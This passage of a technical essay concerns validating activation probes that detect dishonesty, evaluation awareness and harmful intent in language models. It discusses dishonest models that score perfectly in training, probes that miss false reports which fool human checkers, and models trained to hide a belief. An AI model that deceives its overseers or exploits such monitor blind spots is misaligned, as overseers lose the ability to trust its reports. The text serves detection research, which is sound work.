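The same answers maximise both objectives in training, so a model that maximises $\tilde U$ scores perfectly. It then gives the engineer's wrong answer on the difficult code, even though it has the information to answer correctly. If the training procedure does not favour some perfectly scoring models over others, it may produce this one, so no such procedure can guarantee an honest model, even when all its feedback is correct.

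The theorem establishes only a possibility and gives no probability. It does not cover a procedure that favours honest models for some other reason, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn. Under a second, stricter theorem, if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. This holds for almost all environments that satisfy some further conditions, one of which is that the model's answer affects only its reward.

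Both theorems concern training from feedback on behaviour. A probe reads activations instead, and Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. But a probe still needs labels, which can be ambiguous in the same way. If a person labels ten reports correctly, the labels fit both "this report is dishonest" and "this person would call it dishonest", and the activations may contain both concepts. To separate the two, the researcher needs reports that would fool that person, labelled from a better source, such as the log.

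## Validating a recovered concept with few labels

Suppose a researcher recovers a direction for dishonesty, sets a threshold, and tests the resulting probe on ten labelled positives held out from training. The probe flags all ten. If its true recall were $r$, it would flag all of ten random positives with probability $r^{10}$, which is 5% at $r = 0.74$. The 95% confidence lower bound on recall is therefore only about 74%. A single miss would reduce the bound to 61%. With three positives and no misses, the bound is only 37%, and reaching 95% takes 59 positives with no misses.

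By the same reasoning, if the probe flags none of $n$ negatives, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$, or about 0.1% when $n = 3{,}000$.

Both bounds assume that the test examples are independent random draws from the cases the probe will be used on. Ten dishonest reports from one conversation may provide little more information than one. If people noticed all ten because the reports contradicted the log, the result is weak evidence about recall on reports that mislead by omission.

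### Rare concepts and false alarms

Suppose one report in 10,000 is dishonest and the probe has a recall of 90%. A million reports would then include 100 dishonest ones, and the probe would catch 90 of them. The table shows how many of its alarms are correct.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million reports | Share of alarms that are correct | Negatives without an alarm needed to support this rate |
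|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | about 30,000 |

A balanced test set hides this problem. If half the examples were positive, as in the test sets of Tyagi and Heimersheim, 99% of the alarms from the probe in the first row would be correct.

An unlabelled pool can help to estimate the false-alarm rate. If a share $\pi$ of the pool is positive and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of the pool that the probe flags is

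$$a = \pi r + (1-\pi)f = f + \pi(r-f).$$

If the probe flags positives at least as often as negatives, the share of the pool it flags, $a$, is at least the false-alarm rate $f$ and exceeds it by at most $\pi$, the share of positives. The researcher can therefore use $a$ as a cautious estimate of $f$ without labelling anything, provided that the pool resembles the reports the probe will meet in use. If the researcher knows only that at most one report in 1,000 is dishonest, $a$ may be too high by up to 0.1 percentage points. That error is small compared with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it is ten times a rate of 0.01%.

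The pool is much less useful for estimating recall, because the researcher can't see which positives the probe missed. In the first row of the table, suppose people check all 10,089 alarms and 1,000 random reports that the probe didn't flag, and find no dishonesty in those 1,000. Up to 0.3% of the unflagged reports, or nearly 3,000, could still be dishonest, so recall could be as low as 3%. The researcher could estimate recall by assuming that the positives' scores follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian, but at this prevalence the pool contains too few positives to check that assumption.

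### Control tasks with random labels

A high score on new examples shows that a probe detects something that goes with the labels, but not what. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed one alternative explanation, which is that the probe has memorised the task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as

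$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Ranking ELMo's first two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective.

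Low selectivity is hard to interpret because the control score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control score dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike any real language task, because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation.

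The original design doesn't carry over well to dishonesty. Common words appear in both its training and test sets, so a probe can memorise their tags, but each report appears only once, so a probe trained on random labels will score at chance on new reports, whatever its capacity. Abdelwahab and colleagues used a similar control for their concept probes, training on random labels and testing on the true ones. This can expose a mistake in the procedure, but a probe for a correlate of ambition would pass it as easily as a probe for ambition itself.

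Shuffling labels within groups makes the control more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Because some positions succeed more often than others, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

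For dishonesty, the groups could be failed and successful tasks. In the earlier example of 100 reports, 40 of the 60 reports on failed tasks were dishonest and all 40 reports on successful tasks were honest. A probe that detects only failure has an AUROC of 0.83 on the real labels, and shuffling the labels among the failed tasks barely changes this. If the real probe reaches 0.95, it must also separate dishonest from honest reports of failure. This rules out failure as the whole explanation, but the probe could still be detecting another correlate that nobody grouped by.

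### A baseline that sees only the text

Another check is to train a simple classifier on the words alone, using the same examples. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. Each probe was trained to separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of ordinary ones, and was over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequency of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, with most results above 95%. The probes did much worse on new datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data but detected only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in a different collection.

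Other probes pass this check. McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations did significantly better than a classifier based on word statistics. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicting whether a model would intervene beat such a classifier only modestly before the model reasoned about the situation, but by a wide margin afterwards. This suggests the reasoning added information that wasn't evident from the prompt's words.

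The result depends on how good the baseline is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and used the best as its baseline. A probe that beats all of these could still be detecting a correlate of the concept, such as task failure, which simple text features can miss because writers express it in many ways.

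The researcher can train a text classifier to predict the probe's scores on the unlabelled pool, which provides thousands of examples. A classifier trained on only ten labels would be as unreliable as a probe trained on ten. If the classifier predicts the scores well, the words with the largest weights suggest what the probe detects. If they are "error" and "unable", for instance, the probe may be detecting failure.

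### Reversing the correlate

The researcher can test for a suspected correlate on examples where either the correlate or the concept is present, but not both. For the failed-task candidate discussed earlier, these are honest reports of failed tasks and dishonest reports of successful ones.

Such a test needs few labels. Suppose a probe detects either dishonesty or failure with 90% accuracy, and the researcher wants to know which. On reports where only one of the two is present, a dishonesty probe would be right about dishonesty 90% of the time and a failure probe 10% of the time. Five such reports are enough to tell them apart, since a failure probe would get a majority right less than 1% of the time. On random reports, where failure and dishonesty agree 80% of the time, a failure probe would be right about dishonesty 74% of the time. Distinguishing that from 90% takes about 60 labels for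 a 5% risk of error.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one about bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the altered prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also gave false positives on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

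The test can also be run on probes for a model's awareness of being tested. Benchmark questions usually have a recognisable format, so a probe may detect the format instead of the awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) moved prompts between formats and found that probes trained in the standard way largely followed the benchmark's structure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tried to avoid this problem by matching each of its 16 training pairs in style, length and topic. This makes format a less likely explanation for the direction it found, but only a test with the formats reversed could rule it out.

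A probe can fail a reversed or shifted test even when the activations contain the concept. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for whether an answer is correct did badly on unfamiliar kinds of data. Probes trained separately on each kind did well, so the information was still decodable, but the first probes had the wrong direction for it. *Latent Undertow* (2026) similarly concludes that probes for malicious prompts had learned a mixture of intent and surface features that correlated with intent in the training data. Their best average AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.918 when the researchers left each test dataset out of training.

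Passing doesn't settle the matter either, since the test covers only the correlates that somebody thought of reversing.

### Agreement between probes

Many probes can fit the same labels, so the researcher can train several and check how similar they are. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on separate sets of 500 comments had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

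A similarity of 0.25 between probes can understate how well each one matches the true direction. If each probe's direction is the true direction plus independent noise, and its cosine with the true direction is $c$, then two probes have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other. A similarity of 0.25 would then mean that each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, and averaging the ten probes would raise this to 0.88. For the earlier probes with ten positives, which had a cosine of 0.19 with the true direction, the similarity between probes would be below 0.04.

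Comparing the probes' scores on the unlabelled pool is more useful than comparing their weights, because weight differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the scores. If the scores disagree, the labels have not determined the concept, and the researcher can next label the examples where the scores differ. Even if the scores agree, the probes may all have learned the same correlate of the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that linear probes for whether a question is answerable were very similar across training runs, yet all did badly on one of the unfamiliar datasets.

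### Choosing a layer without spare positives

Before any of these checks, researchers must choose a layer and settings such as the penalty on large weights. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on labelled validation examples. With few labels, much of that score can be due to chance.

With five positives and five negatives in the validation set, a useless probe, whose scores are unrelated to the labels, reaches an AUROC of 0.8 or higher 7.5% of the time. If a model has 32 layers and the results at different layers were independent, the best of 32 useless probes would reach 0.8 in 92% of cases. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real probability is lower, but even with five independent choices it would be 32%. Reporting whichever sign does better on these ten examples also inflates the score, raising a useless probe's average AUROC from 0.5 to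 about 0.65.

One way to avoid inflating the test score is to choose the layer and other settings without using the scarce labels, though a layer chosen in advance may suit the new concept poorly. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance and, for spam, used a layer that had worked in an earlier study. When they instead tuned the penalty by cross-validation, they didn't count the positive examples used for tuning, so those results understate how many labels a researcher would need.

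The researcher can also choose the layer using a related task with plenty of labels. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes for unanswerable questions, chose a common layer based on performance within the training domains. For one of its tests on a new domain, it reported the best layer's result but described this as an optimistic upper bound.

*Why2Speak* used nested cross-validation, which includes the choice of probe in the test. With ten positives, the researcher could set one aside with some negatives, choose the layer using the other nine, score the positive set aside, and repeat this for each of the ten. No positive influences the choice of the probe that scores it, so the estimate is fair, though still imprecise. The method can fail with even fewer positives. In *The cognitive companion* (2026), the cross-validated AUROC was undefined for a dataset with three positives,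 presumably because some test portions contained none.

### Undetected failure

All of these checks require someone who can label the test examples correctly. Nobody can do this for some concepts, and a probe would be most valuable for those concepts.

In the earlier example, an engineer checks a model's reports on code but misses some bugs. A probe meant to detect false reports could instead learn to detect the reports that the engineer would dispute. The engineer would investigate each alarm and agree with it. The probe would never flag the false reports that fool the engineer, and nobody would have a reason to recheck them, so its record would be perfect even though it had found the wrong concept.

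Canavan and colleagues describe a silent failure, in which a method's inadequacy goes unseen until it fails catastrophically. This could happen with a method used to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Smith and colleagues make a related point about strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They allow that a detector trained on simple cases may generalise to strategic deception, but researchers can't demonstrate that it does without examples they can label with confidence. A developer would want such evidence before doing something as costly as pausing a deployment.

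Canavan and colleagues propose validating methods on datasets built to have the same difficulties as the real task. The researcher starts with questions whose answers are known, hides the answers from the method, and adds a difficulty, such as a professor's opinion that is more salient than the truth. The researcher then uses the hidden answers to check whether the method found the right concept. This is a much stronger test than an ordinary benchmark, and a method that fails it probably shouldn't be trusted on the real task.

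Researchers can also construct the model by fine-tuning it on documents about a fictional world, in the hope that it will believe them, and then training it to deny that belief. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether the model holds the belief is still as hard as for any other model. If the model hides the belief well, asking won't help. They suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, if a model has learned to believe the user is a woman and not to reveal this, the belief may still change its advice.

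Passing a constructed test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks could have others. If a method passes on all ten constructed datasets, the calculation at the start of this section doesn't support a 74% chance of success on the real task, because the real task isn't a random draw from the datasets people know how to build.
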